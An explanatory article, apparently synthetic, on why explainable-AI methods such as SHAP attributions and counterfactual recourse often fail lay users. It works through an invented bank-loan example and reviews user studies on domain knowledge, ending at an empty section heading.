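# Limits of Explainable AI for Lay Users

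## What explanation methods offer and what they assume

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that give people reasons for what an AI system did. When a bank's model refuses a loan or a hospital's model flags a scan, the method might list the factors that weighed most or show a similar past case. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) defines the field by its aim of making AI understandable to people and includes any technical means to that aim.

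Explainable AI (XAI) dates back to the early 1970s, when researchers built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections using hand-written rules. It could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules behind it. This doesn't work for a machine learning model, because its settings come from data. A modern neural network has millions of settings or more, and nobody chose any of them for a reason. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit deep learning, the training of large networks of this kind, with making XAI a thriving field. In 58 papers, most of them surveys, they found five reasons for wanting explanations. Regulators want to check decisions against the law. Companies have to follow rules and deal with distrustful customers. Scientists hope to learn from the patterns a model has found, developers need to find its faults, and the people it affects want to know whether it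 treated them fairly.

### Five kinds of explanation

A glass-box model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly, like a straight-line formula or a short set of rules. A taxi fare, for example, is a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre and a rate per minute of waiting, and any passenger can redo the sum. Liao and Varshney note that such models can perform about as well as opaque ones on well-organised data with meaningful inputs. Developers often choose opaque models anyway, for their accuracy on a given dataset or because a ready-made one is available. Opaque models need post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for a finished model or answer.

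Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. For an email in the spam folder, the word "prize" might score plus 0.4, an unknown sender plus 0.3, and your own name in the greeting minus 0.2. LIME, a popular technique, makes many slightly altered copies of the email, runs the model on each and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only for emails similar to this one. SHAP, the main alternative, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. The inputs are the players, and each one's score is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all combinations of the others.

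A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 does not get a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. For a model *g* and a case *x*, the procedure looks for the case *x′* closest to *x* for which *g(x′)* differs from *g(x)*. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still gives this as the usual definition. To measure closeness, somebody has to decide how many pounds of income are as far as one year in a job. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues also point out, in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025), that one decision always has any number of counterfactuals.

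Example-based explanations show similar cases from the data the system learned from. An online house valuation might come with three nearby houses of the same size and their sale prices, much as an estate agent would provide.

Some systems explain an output with a written reason, as when a navigation app recommends the ring road "because of an accident in the centre". Developers can train a system to write the kind of reason a person would give for the same output. Liao and Varshney call the result "a complete approximation", but say it may help laypeople get a sense of whether a prediction is sound. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write reasons on request. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) includes these among the explanations that may not accurately reflect the model's computation.

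### Two kinds of knowledge, and people who have neither

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, separates the intended audience's domain knowledge from its knowledge of AI. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject a system decides on, such as lending or medicine. An engineer at a bank may know the model well but little about credit. A loan officer is more like the domain experts in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), who have deep knowledge of their field and little or no expertise in machine learning. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) adds recipients of explanations who may know neither the domain nor the technology and have only a basic knowledge of how the world works.

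A lay user is someone who uses or is affected by an AI system and has no special training in AI or in the subject the system decides on. Some authors use "lay" more loosely. The lay audience in *On Two XAI Cultures* (2021) consists of compliance and legal staff at an American lender, nearly all with law degrees. They are experts in lending rules but not in AI, so their success with an explanation is weak evidence that a loan applicant would understand it.

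### The two assumptions

Many explanation methods work only if two assumptions are true. The knowledge assumption is that the reader already has a view of what a good reason looks like in the subject, and so can notice a bad one. The stability assumption is that the relation the explanation describes still holds when the reader acts on it.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a strong argument for the knowledge assumption. Let *f* be the true answer for every case and *g* the model's answer, so that the model errs wherever the two differ. Nearly all explanation methods compute their output from *g* alone. A reader who has seen the prediction already knows what *g* gives for this case, and such an explanation adds detail about *g* but nothing about *f*. To suspect an error, the reader needs some knowledge of *f* from elsewhere.

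Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort articles by topic. The explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this string with the category "sports", and may even get good at predicting the model's output, but it cannot tell whether the connection is sensible. A human reader can tell by seeing that an input is irrelevant or improper (such as race in a forecast of reoffending) or that it pushes the forecast the wrong way (such as more education raising the predicted risk). Someone without any such intuition does best to follow the model.

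The proof assumes that the prediction is already the best the model can do and that the explanation draws only on the model. If the developers add a track record, for instance that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on a certain word, a reader can learn something about its errors without knowing the subject. Readers can also learn about the subject itself from explanations. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because paid writers inventing a stay named the city but left out the street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out gains domain knowledge, but she has to infer the reason herself because the explanation only highlights the word.

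Other authors include the same requirement in their definitions. Saeed and Omlin define interpretability as the degree to which an explanation makes sense given the audience's domain knowledge. Mattioli and colleagues quote a condition for trustworthy AI, which is that the model's reasoning must match "the user's priors of agreeable reasoning". Users without such priors cannot make that comparison.

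Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the stability assumption, which is that the model will stay the same while a person acts on its explanation. Lenders routinely retrain their credit models when a recession arrives or borrowers change their habits, possibly in response to earlier explanations. An applicant who spends a year raising her income may find that the model's approval criteria have changed.

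The relation can also stop holding when the model hasn't changed. Under distribution shift, the data a model is used on differ from its training data, so an accurate explanation of the model may no longer be a good guide to the world. Even when only one person is unlike anyone in the training data (an out-of-distribution case), LIME or SHAP will still return a neat set of numbers for her. An experienced loan officer might discount those numbers, knowing that last year's salaries mean less in a recession. The two assumptions are therefore connected, because domain knowledge is one of the few defences a reader has when stability fails.

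### Where the assumptions come from

Both assumptions were reasonable for the people who first used these methods. A developer looking for faults in a model usually knows the right answers and reads the explanation minutes after producing it. Wachter and colleagues observed in 2017 that machine learning research on explanation dealt mainly with debugging and with approximations for programmers and researchers. Five years later, Liao and Varshney found that developers and researchers were still the main intended users of many methods. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, argue that a system one developer can explain to another remains a black box to a user who cannot follow the explanation.

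The stability assumption comes partly from how developers test models. They commonly shuffle one dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. Both parts then come from the same place and time, so a relation in one will almost certainly hold in the other. One image classifier, reported in 2017, had learned to recognise photographs of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. A random split puts tagged photographs in both the training and test sets, so the test score looks fine. Reed and colleagues note more generally that accuracy figures mislead if the data are unrepresentative of the cases the system will be used on. An explanation can help a lay user notice the horse classifier's error, since anybody would recognise a highlighted tag as a bad reason. An explanation that cites a debt ratio is harder to judge, because fewer people know what a sound ratio looks like.

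Surveys of explainable AI mostly find that its intended readers are experts. In *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, Emamirad, Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues (2023) judged that most work is organised around methods and is typically meaningful only to "domain experts", a term they use loosely enough to include AI developers. Only two of the earlier surveys they compared addressed the needs of end users. *MetaExplainer* (2025) reports that even for actual domain experts, the output of standard methods often lacks the context they need to act. Studies that do test explanations on people may use unrepresentative participants. The experiment in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used 32 undergraduates and required them to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations relied on probabilities and other quantitative ideas.

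Most papers on explainable AI do not report testing explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one. The figure is surely too low, because a keyword search misses user studies that the abstract describes in other words. A smaller survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user tests in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. By either count, most claims that a method is understandable rest on the judgement of the people who made it.

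### The case for explanations to ordinary people

Wachter and colleagues did have lay users in mind. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result. They argued that none of this requires the public to understand how algorithms work. Conveying millions of interacting variables to a layperson is extremely hard, so a counterfactual describes only the external facts on which the decision depended. To deal with retraining, Wachter and colleagues proposed, as Barocas and colleagues report, that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the recommended change would then get the loan even if the model has since changed.

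This reply does remove the need for knowledge of AI, but the need for domain knowledge is harder to remove. An applicant can see that the lender has her income wrong, and she can object to an obviously improper reason, but she probably cannot judge whether £45,000 is a sensible threshold for this loan. Barocas and colleagues add that people can turn a recommended change into an action only because they already know something about how the two connect. The promise would solve the problem of retraining by placing a duty on lenders, but it would not make the explanation itself more durable.

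### What a study can measure

Researchers have measured whether explanations help in at least four ways. The easiest measure to collect is the feeling of understanding, but it is weak evidence. Suh and colleagues found that many papers did little more than ask participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no. In a harder test, participants predict what the model will output for a new case, or what it would output if one input changed. The third measure is trust, which researchers assess with questionnaires or by how often people go along with the system. The fourth is the quality of the person's final decision, scored against the right answer.

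Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with quantitative user studies and found that every behavioural measure tested how well people understood the model, its errors or the right answer. Success on one measure need not carry over to another. The alien in their example could predict the model flawlessly and still decide no better than the model does. Which measure matters depends on the lay user's position. Someone choosing whether to follow a machine's medical advice needs to make good decisions, while a refused applicant looking for recourse, meaning steps that would turn the refusal into an approval, can directly use the ability to predict the model.

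Increasing users' trust in a system helps only when the system is right. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: a good answer goes to waste |
| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance: the error goes through | Appropriate reliance |

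Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person who accepts every answer also gets 80. Suppose explanations then make her doubt 25 of the answers, and she switches to the opposite answer each time. If she is no better than chance at spotting errors, about 20 of those 25 were correct, and her score falls to about 65. Her score rises above 80 only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong. An experimenter who recorded only that she accepted 75 of the 100 answers could not tell how well she did, because her score could be anywhere from 55 to 95.

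## A refused loan: how an explanation depends on knowledge and on stable data

A model with two inputs is enough to show how much an explanation depends on what its reader knows and on data that stay put. The following example is invented. A bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.04 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 0.5 × missed payments

and lends to anyone who scores 1.0 or more. One applicant earns £30,000 and has missed one payment. She scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.70, so the bank refuses her. Anyone with the formula could check this sum, but suppose that the bank keeps the formula private and sends her an explanation instead.

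### Two correct lists of reasons

The bank might send a feature attribution from SHAP. In a straight-line formula an input adds the same amount whatever the others are, so there is no need to average over combinations of them. If the inputs are also statistically independent, each one's number (its Shapley value) comes from the formula that Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use for linear models:

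attribution = weight × (value − average)

The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, usually the people in the training data.

Suppose that people in the reference group earn £40,000 and have missed half a payment, on average. After a downturn, the bank recalculates the averages from recent applicants and gets £32,000 and one and a half missed payments. The applicant asks why she was refused, once before the change and once after.

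| | Averages of 40 and 0.5 | Averages of 32 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.35 | 0.53 |
| Her income | 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.40 | 0.04 × (30 − 32) = −0.08 |
| Her missed payment | −0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.25 | −0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = +0.25 |
| Her score | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both lists are correct. The model, the applicant and her score are the same in each, but the missed payment counts against her in the first list and in her favour in the second. This is because one missed payment was worse than usual before the downturn and is better than usual after it.

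To read either list correctly, she has to know that the numbers compare her with other people, and who those people are. The model subtracts 0.5 for every missed payment, both before and after the downturn, so the plus sign does not mean that missing payments helps. If she took the +0.25 as a sign that her payment record was fine and missed another payment, her score would fall from 0.70 to 0.20.

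She also needs the threshold, which neither list contains. The second list adds up to +0.17, so she scores better than the average applicant. The bank still refuses her because the average applicant now scores 0.53, well below the threshold of 1.0. A careful reader who added up the list could reasonably conclude that the bank had made a mistake.

The applicant lacks some knowledge of AI, such as the fact that SHAP measures each feature's effect relative to an average. She also lacks domain knowledge. A loan officer would know that missed payments become common in a downturn, and would have a view on how much a single one should matter. The bank could fix part of the problem by adding "compared with other recent applicants" to the explanation. It would still have to choose the reference group, and no choice is obviously right. The old averages come from the people the model learned from, and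 the new ones come from the people now applying alongside her.

### One change that would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation doesn't use the averages. With one missed payment, the applicant needs an income of (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 0.04 = 37.5, so the bank can tell her that £37,500 would have been enough. This is easier to act on than a list of signed decimals, and it stays the same when the pool of applicants changes, as long as the bank keeps the same formula and threshold.

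The explanation also leaves out that a record with no missed payments would have been enough on her present income, giving her a score of 1.2. She can't undo a missed payment, but if the bank counts only the past twelve months, she may just have to wait. That would be far easier than earning another £7,500 a year, but she would need to know how lenders count missed payments to think of it.

Developers try to prevent impossible advice by restricting the search. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) follows the usual practice of allowing only "actionable" changes, which rules out advice to change one's race or gender. But whether a change is possible depends on the person as well as the input. People can generally change their income, but a pensioner may have no way to raise hers by a quarter.

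Changing one input can also alter another. Suppose the applicant leaves her job to retrain for a better one and misses a second payment during the course. She now needs £50,000. Some methods try to allow for such links, but they require a diagram of what causes what. Upadhyay and colleagues had such a diagram for only one of their three real datasets.

A change can even raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the imaginary case of a university that counts the books an applicant's family owns because the number is thought to correlate with academic ability. A family could buy 1,000 books and improve the applicant's chances, though the purchase by itself would not improve her academic ability. Advice like this seems especially likely to stop working, since a university that noticed families buying books for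 this reason would have a good reason to change its model.

Software has to choose one counterfactual from all the possible ones, using criteria that conflict with each other. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the common ones: the change should reverse the decision, be small, involve few inputs, be possible for the person, and lead to a case that resembles real people. He reports that many of the measures for these properties contradict one another, and that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals. The applicant receives a single sentence about £37,500 and isn't told about the conflicting criteria or the other possible counterfactuals.

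### Reading in what isn't there

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Its 200 participants were recruited in Britain, and 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. They saw predictions of whether somebody had a high risk of a chronic disease, from one of two glass-box models (a decision tree or a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability). Because the models were transparent, the researchers could make sure that every explanation was accurate. Any misreading therefore came from the presentation or the reader, not from a bad approximation.

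Each participant saw four explanations: the model itself, a counterfactual, a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall, and a map of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied. Each explanation came with two statements to mark as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart came with the statement that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how important each input was, but not whether raising it would raise or lower the prediction.

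Participants were right about statements that the explanation settled 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on statements it did not settle. Even with counterfactuals, the best format for these statements, only 39% of participants recognised that they could not tell. The map and the bar chart, the two formats people understood best, were also the ones they over-read most. Participants who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at noticing the gaps. With the bar chart and the model itself, those who missed the gap were significantly more confident than those who saw it.

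Part of this result may come from the quiz format, since people expect a question to have an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, when four would have been right, but a bank's letter doesn't offer that option at all. The study differs more from the loan example in its medical setting and its bar chart, which described the whole model rather than one person's case. The finding on counterfactuals applies more directly to the loan. Participants tended to assume that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones. An applicant who made the same assumption would decide that her income was the real problem and ignore her payment record.

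Three of the same researchers worked on a possible remedy. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose giving people two explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and a feature attribution. They had not yet tested the idea on users. In the loan example, it works tolerably well before the downturn. The applicant would read that income counted −0.40, that missed payments counted −0.25, and that an income of £37,500 would have been enough. After the downturn, she would read that income hardly mattered, that her payment record helped her, and that she should earn £7,500 more. Each statement is accurate, but a lay user would have trouble reconciling them.

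### When the advice expires

Suppose the applicant makes none of these mistakes and finds a job that pays £37,500. The first letter was accurate when the bank sent it, but by the time she reapplies, the bank has raised its threshold to 1.2. She scores 1.0, so the bank refuses her again, and the new letter gives the required income as £42,500.

Advice of this kind is fragile because of how developers choose it. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient change will put the applicant right on the threshold, where any tightening would mean another refusal. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved that if the model moves by a random amount that averages zero, advice that requires smaller changes is at least as likely to fail as advice that requires larger ones. They also derived the failure rate for a linear model whose threshold rises by *d*, when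 the advice overshoots the old threshold by amounts that follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, in which small overshoots are the most common. The share that fails is 1 − e^(−*d*/*m*). If the bank's threshold rises by 0.2 and the average overshoot is 0.1, about 86% of the advice fails. Doubling the average overshoot reduces this only to 63%.

To see how often recourse fails on real data, Rawal and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and worked out advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type on a related dataset and counted how much of the advice failed under the second model. The three pairs of datasets were bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, school results from Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit records before and after errors were corrected.

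The failure rates ran from 0 to 100%. On the bail data, 98% of the advice from the method of Wachter and colleagues failed when the models were logistic regressions, but less than 1% failed when they were random forests (large collections of decision trees). On the credit data the order was reversed, with 4% failing for logistic regression and 37% for random forests. A method that took causes into account failed more often with random forests on the credit data, at 96%. On the school data at least 30% of the advice failed whatever the model, but those datasets had fewer than 130 pupils each, and the change tested, from pupils in Jordan to pupils in Kuwait, is not one a pupil would go through while following a year of advice.

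A bank that monitors only its model's accuracy could miss this problem. On the bail data, the logistic regression's accuracy rose from 94% to 95.4%, while nearly all of the advice based on the old version of the model stopped working.

### Advice built to last, and its price

Upadhyay and colleagues responded with Robust Algorithmic Recourse (ROAR), a method that assumes the model's weights may shift within certain limits. Starting from the applicant's present situation, the program finds the shift that would most undermine its current advice, adjusts the advice to cope with that shift, and repeats this until the advice stops changing. At each step, it also tries to keep the change required of the applicant small.

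In the loan example, suppose that the weight on income could fall to 0.035 and the penalty for a missed payment could grow to 0.55. To be safe in that worst case the applicant needs (1.0 + 0.55) ÷ 0.035, or about £44,300. That income would also have survived the rise in the threshold to 1.2 under the old weights. It requires a raise of £14,300 instead of £7,500. (ROAR itself trades the worst case off against the cost, so it doesn't guarantee survival.)

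Upadhyay and colleagues compared ROAR with two older methods on data about German credit, Californian small-business loans from 1989 to 2012, and pupils from two Portuguese schools. The table gives their results for logistic regression. Each percentage is the share of advice that still worked on the new model. The cost is the total size of the changes, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of one input.

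| Change in the data | Closest counterfactual | Actionable recourse | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records, errors corrected | 54%, cost 1.02 | 53%, cost 0.85 | 94%, cost 3.13 |
| Business loans, passage of time | 31%, cost 3.57 | 16%, cost 1.50 | 98%, cost 3.14 |
| Pupils, a different school | 29%, cost 8.37 | 43%, cost 5.29 | 67%, cost 10.88 |

ROAR's advice clearly lasted longer. Upadhyay and colleagues also write that it does so without requiring substantially more change from the applicant, but their figures only partly support this. On the business loans, ROAR required slightly less change than the closest counterfactual but twice as much as actionable recourse. On the credit records, which are nearest to our applicant's case, it required about three times as much change as either. With a neural network in place of logistic regression, 22% of ROAR's advice on the credit records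 failed even on the original model, because the method uses a straight-line approximation of the model.

The costs and failure rates are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. One measure of cost was a distance and the other came from simulated preferences, so neither was based on real people having to earn more money. The failure rates also depend a lot on the details of the experiment. For logistic regression and closest counterfactuals on the German credit data, Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of the advice failed after the correction. Upadhyay and colleagues found 46% for nominally the same test, with a wide spread between repetitions. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for repeating experiments on recourse, reran ROAR and reproduced 36 of 72 figures to within 15%. The survival rates generally matched closely but the costs often differed, so the claim that ROAR's advice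 lasts is better supported than any claim about its cost.

Upadhyay and colleagues admit that their search may miss the best robust advice. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps their formulation but seeks the best advice when there is a known limit on how much the model can change. Other researchers question whether such a limit covers the ways in which advice actually goes wrong.

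*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* shows theoretically that both ordinary and robust recourse are fragile when conditions follow a trend and the future is uncertain. If incomes are rising across the country, for example, an income that is high enough for a loan today may not be high enough in two years. A simple procedure that learns the trend from historical data helped only partly.

People who follow the advice can also make it unreliable. Suppose hundreds of refused applicants reach £37,500 by working overtime they can't keep up. When the bank retrains its model, an income of £37,500 will predict repayment less well than before, and the weight on income will probably fall. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls recourse "performatively valid" if the people who act on it still get the result they wanted from the best model trained on the data they have changed,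 and this advice lacks that property.

Even a fixed scoring formula doesn't protect applicants if the money is limited. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) studies lenders and other institutions that can accept only so many people. If our bank can fund 500 loans and 500 applicants already score above 1.0, it has to raise the threshold when another 100 follow their letters and reach exactly 1.0. The people who did the minimum are the first to fall below the new threshold. The bank's own advice could therefore have caused the rise to 1.2 that excluded the applicant. A promise to honour every letter, of the kind Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to impose, would be hard to keep because the bank would have promised more loans than it can fund.

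The applicant's circumstances may also change between the bank's first and second decisions. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that earlier methods treat the circumstances the bank has not recorded as fixed. She might have a new job with less security, for example. The most flexible of their methods needs records of the same people before and after they acted, which a lender would have to collect first.

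All of these approaches except a binding promise leave the risk with the applicant. With robust recourse, she makes a bigger change than the current model requires, as protection against updates that the bank controls and may never make. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) examines the harms of aiming for robustness and argues for what its subtitle calls "sharing the burden of validity". It draws on the fact that many different models can perform the same task about equally well. A bank choosing between two equally accurate updates could, for instance, pick the one that keeps more of its old letters true.

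### A warning the bank can see

The attributions that confused the applicant after the downturn can be useful to the bank if it keeps the old averages. Measured against those averages, 40 for income and 0.5 for missed payments, the attributions of the original applicants average zero. Those of the applicants who arrive after the downturn average 0.04 × (32 − 40) = −0.32 for income and −0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.50 for missed payments. The bank can see from these two numbers that it is now scoring a different population and roughly how much each input contributes to the difference. If the bank updated the averages every month, as it did for the applicant's second list, the average attributions would always be zero and the bank would lose this warning.

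Mougan and colleagues call such a change in the distribution of explanations "explanation shift". Their detector computes attributions for a set of familiar cases and a set of new ones, then trains a second, simple model to tell which set an explanation came from. If the second model does no better than chance, the old model is treating the new cases much as it treated the familiar ones. If it does better, its weights show which inputs are responsible for the shift.

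The method can detect changes that don't show up in the scores. Suppose that average income falls by £5,000 while the average number of missed payments falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The average score stays at 1.35, so a bank that monitored only scores might see nothing unusual, but the average attributions would be −0.20 for income and +0.20 for missed payments. Mougan and colleagues prove that the reverse cannot happen, because two cases with different predictions must also have different attributions. The method also ignores changes in any input that has no weight in the model, because the attribution for that input is always zero.

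For a formula as simple as the bank's, attributions are just the inputs on a different scale, so checking the inputs would work almost as well. Checking attributions has a greater advantage when a model's inputs interact. In one test, Mougan and colleagues generated 50,000 cases before and after a change that made two inputs slightly correlated but kept each input's own distribution the same. Checks on the attributions detected the change with near certainty, while checks on the separate inputs found nothing. A sample that large makes even a small difference detectable, so the test shows that a signal exists but gives little indication of whether a bank should worry about it. The detector also doesn't show that the model has become less accurate, which the bank can learn only by waiting to see who repays.

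The applicant can't use any of this, because the warning comes from comparing thousands of explanations and she has only one, or two if she applies again. The detector also wouldn't have flagged the rise in the threshold, because that change leaves every attribution the same.

Stefanowski finds the same gap in how researchers evaluate explanations. Most explanation methods assume one model and one fixed body of data, so their explanations can become stale or misleading when the data change. The usual measures miss this because they check an explanation at a single moment. The advice to earn £37,500 would do very well on such measures, because on the day of the letter it reversed the decision by changing only one input, and no smaller raise would have worked. Those facts were irrelevant a year later.

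He and his colleagues have started to track explanations over time. In one study they gave groups of similar people a shared counterfactual, recomputed it as new data arrived, and compared the directions of the old and new advice. A large difference suggests that the model's decision boundary has moved. For our applicant's group, the advice went from "earn £7,500 more" to "earn £12,500 more". Comparing directions alone would miss this change, because only the distance grew. The researchers also track where the groups lie and how well the model performs. These tools are for analysts who can see the whole stream of data, and the letter sent to a lay user still doesn't say how long its advice will hold.

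## Unfamiliar digits and forest types: experiments that vary what people know

The loan applicant knew little about AI or lending, so her case can't show how much each gap in her knowledge matters. An experiment can isolate the effect of domain knowledge by giving people the same kind of explanation for a subject they know well and for one they don't.

### Errors in a script the participants couldn't read

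In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested people on familiar and unfamiliar handwritten digits. They showed 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland the ordinary digits 0 to 9 and digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. A neural network had classified every digit, and the participants judged whether it had done so correctly.

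Each page showed a digit, the network's answer and an example-based explanation made up of the three training images closest to the digit in the features the network relied on. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the answer was correct and how helpful they found the explanation. Everyone saw 21 digits in each of the two scripts, and the network was right about 12 and wrong about nine in each set.

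Participants also saw a typical image of every digit with its label before each block, so they had some idea of what the Kannada digits looked like. But they lacked a sense of how much a digit can vary. An English reader knows that a 2 can have a loop and still be a 2, but that a closed loop at the top makes it an 8. A newcomer to Kannada can't tell a sloppy version of one digit from a neat version of another.

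| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the network was right (1–5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Agreement when the network was wrong (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that participants spotted | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct answers (1–5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for errors (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

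For the two percentages, Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the answer and 1 or 2 as rejecting it. Their totals for correct answers fall slightly short of the number of ratings, which suggests they left out the neutral 3s. If they did the same for errors, participants who gave a non-neutral rating to a Kannada error called it correct more often than not.

The network made far more errors in the experiment than it would in use, where it is about 96% accurate. If participants judged 100 typical Kannada digits at the rates in the table, they would spot fewer than two of the four errors and wrongly reject nine or ten correct answers, so about 85% of their rejections would be mistakes. With ordinary digits, they would spot about three of the four errors and hardly ever reject a correct answer. This assumes that people don't become more trusting when errors are rare, which they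 might. But it suggests that a reader without domain knowledge would do better to accept every Kannada answer than to reject the ones she doubts.

Participants were much worse at catching the system's errors in one script than in the other. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in both scripts, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. Despite this difference, their answers to questionnaires on trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between scripts.

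Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations did not help people spot errors in the unfamiliar Kannada script, but their experiment can't show this because everybody saw explanations. They describe an earlier experiment with ordinary digits that did include a group without explanations. People who saw the three examples still recognised the network's errors, but rated them as less wrong than people who saw no examples did. This is a reason to worry about the same effect in Kannada, where readers have less knowledge to set against the examples, but neither experiment measured it.

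### Reoffending and trees

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared several types of explanation and included groups that received none. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. They chose these tasks because people feel they know more about crime than about forests. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

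Each person judged 32 cases, making a first prediction, then seeing the model's prediction, then making a final one. Apart from the control group, participants also saw one of four explanations:

- how important each input was to the model overall;
- a feature attribution for the case at hand, which Wang and Yin call "feature contribution";
- similar cases from the data;
- a counterfactual.

Wang and Yin then tested whether each type of explanation did three things. The first was to improve people's understanding of the model. According to Chen, Feng and colleagues, participants had to guess what the model would predict for a given profile, pick out the inputs that influenced the prediction most and least, and say how changing one input would affect it. The second was to help people recognise when the model was uncertain, so the 32 cases included some on which the model had high confidence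 and some on which it had low confidence. The third was to help people calibrate their trust, which is close to appropriate reliance.

On the forest task, many of the explanations passed none of the three tests. On the reoffending task, feature attribution passed more of them than the other types of explanation, while counterfactuals did not seem to help participants calibrate their trust. *Are Explanations Helpful?* presents the counterfactual result as notable because researchers consider counterfactuals similar to the way people explain decisions to each other. The result makes sense, however, because participants had to judge whether a prediction was right, and a counterfactual helps little with that, though it is useful to a refused applicant.

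A longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments and adds a more complex type of model. Again, many explanations failed every test on the unfamiliar subject, and feature attribution did best on the familiar one. This makes it less likely that the result depended on one simple model, but the paper isn't an independent replication.

### What happens without an expectation

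Both experiments fit the argument of Chen, Feng and colleagues that readers notice a bad reason only when it conflicts with what they expect. Most people would find it odd if a model counted a defendant's age of 60 as a sign that he would reoffend, because they expect people to grow out of crime. But they would have no opinion about whether an elevation of 2,900 metres is evidence for spruce, so a forest explanation that a forester might find absurd looks as good to them as a sensible one.

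Chen, Feng and colleagues tested this by controlling how each prediction and explanation related to what people believed. Removing participants' intuitions about the task made them agree with the predictions more often. Participants also agreed more when an explanation was consistent with their intuitions. The researchers say these experiments support their theory but do not directly prove its theorems. Both findings are about agreement rather than the quality of decisions.

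The Kannada results support only a weaker version of the mechanism. If every explanation had looked equally good, participants would have rated correct and incorrect answers the same. The gap between the two ratings shrank by more than half, from 2.65 points for ordinary digits to 1.11 for Kannada, but it didn't disappear. Participants had seen a typical image of each digit, and even that little knowledge seems to have helped. They were also less willing to accept correct answers, so the lack of knowledge made them unsure about both correct and incorrect ones.

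### When the expectation is wrong

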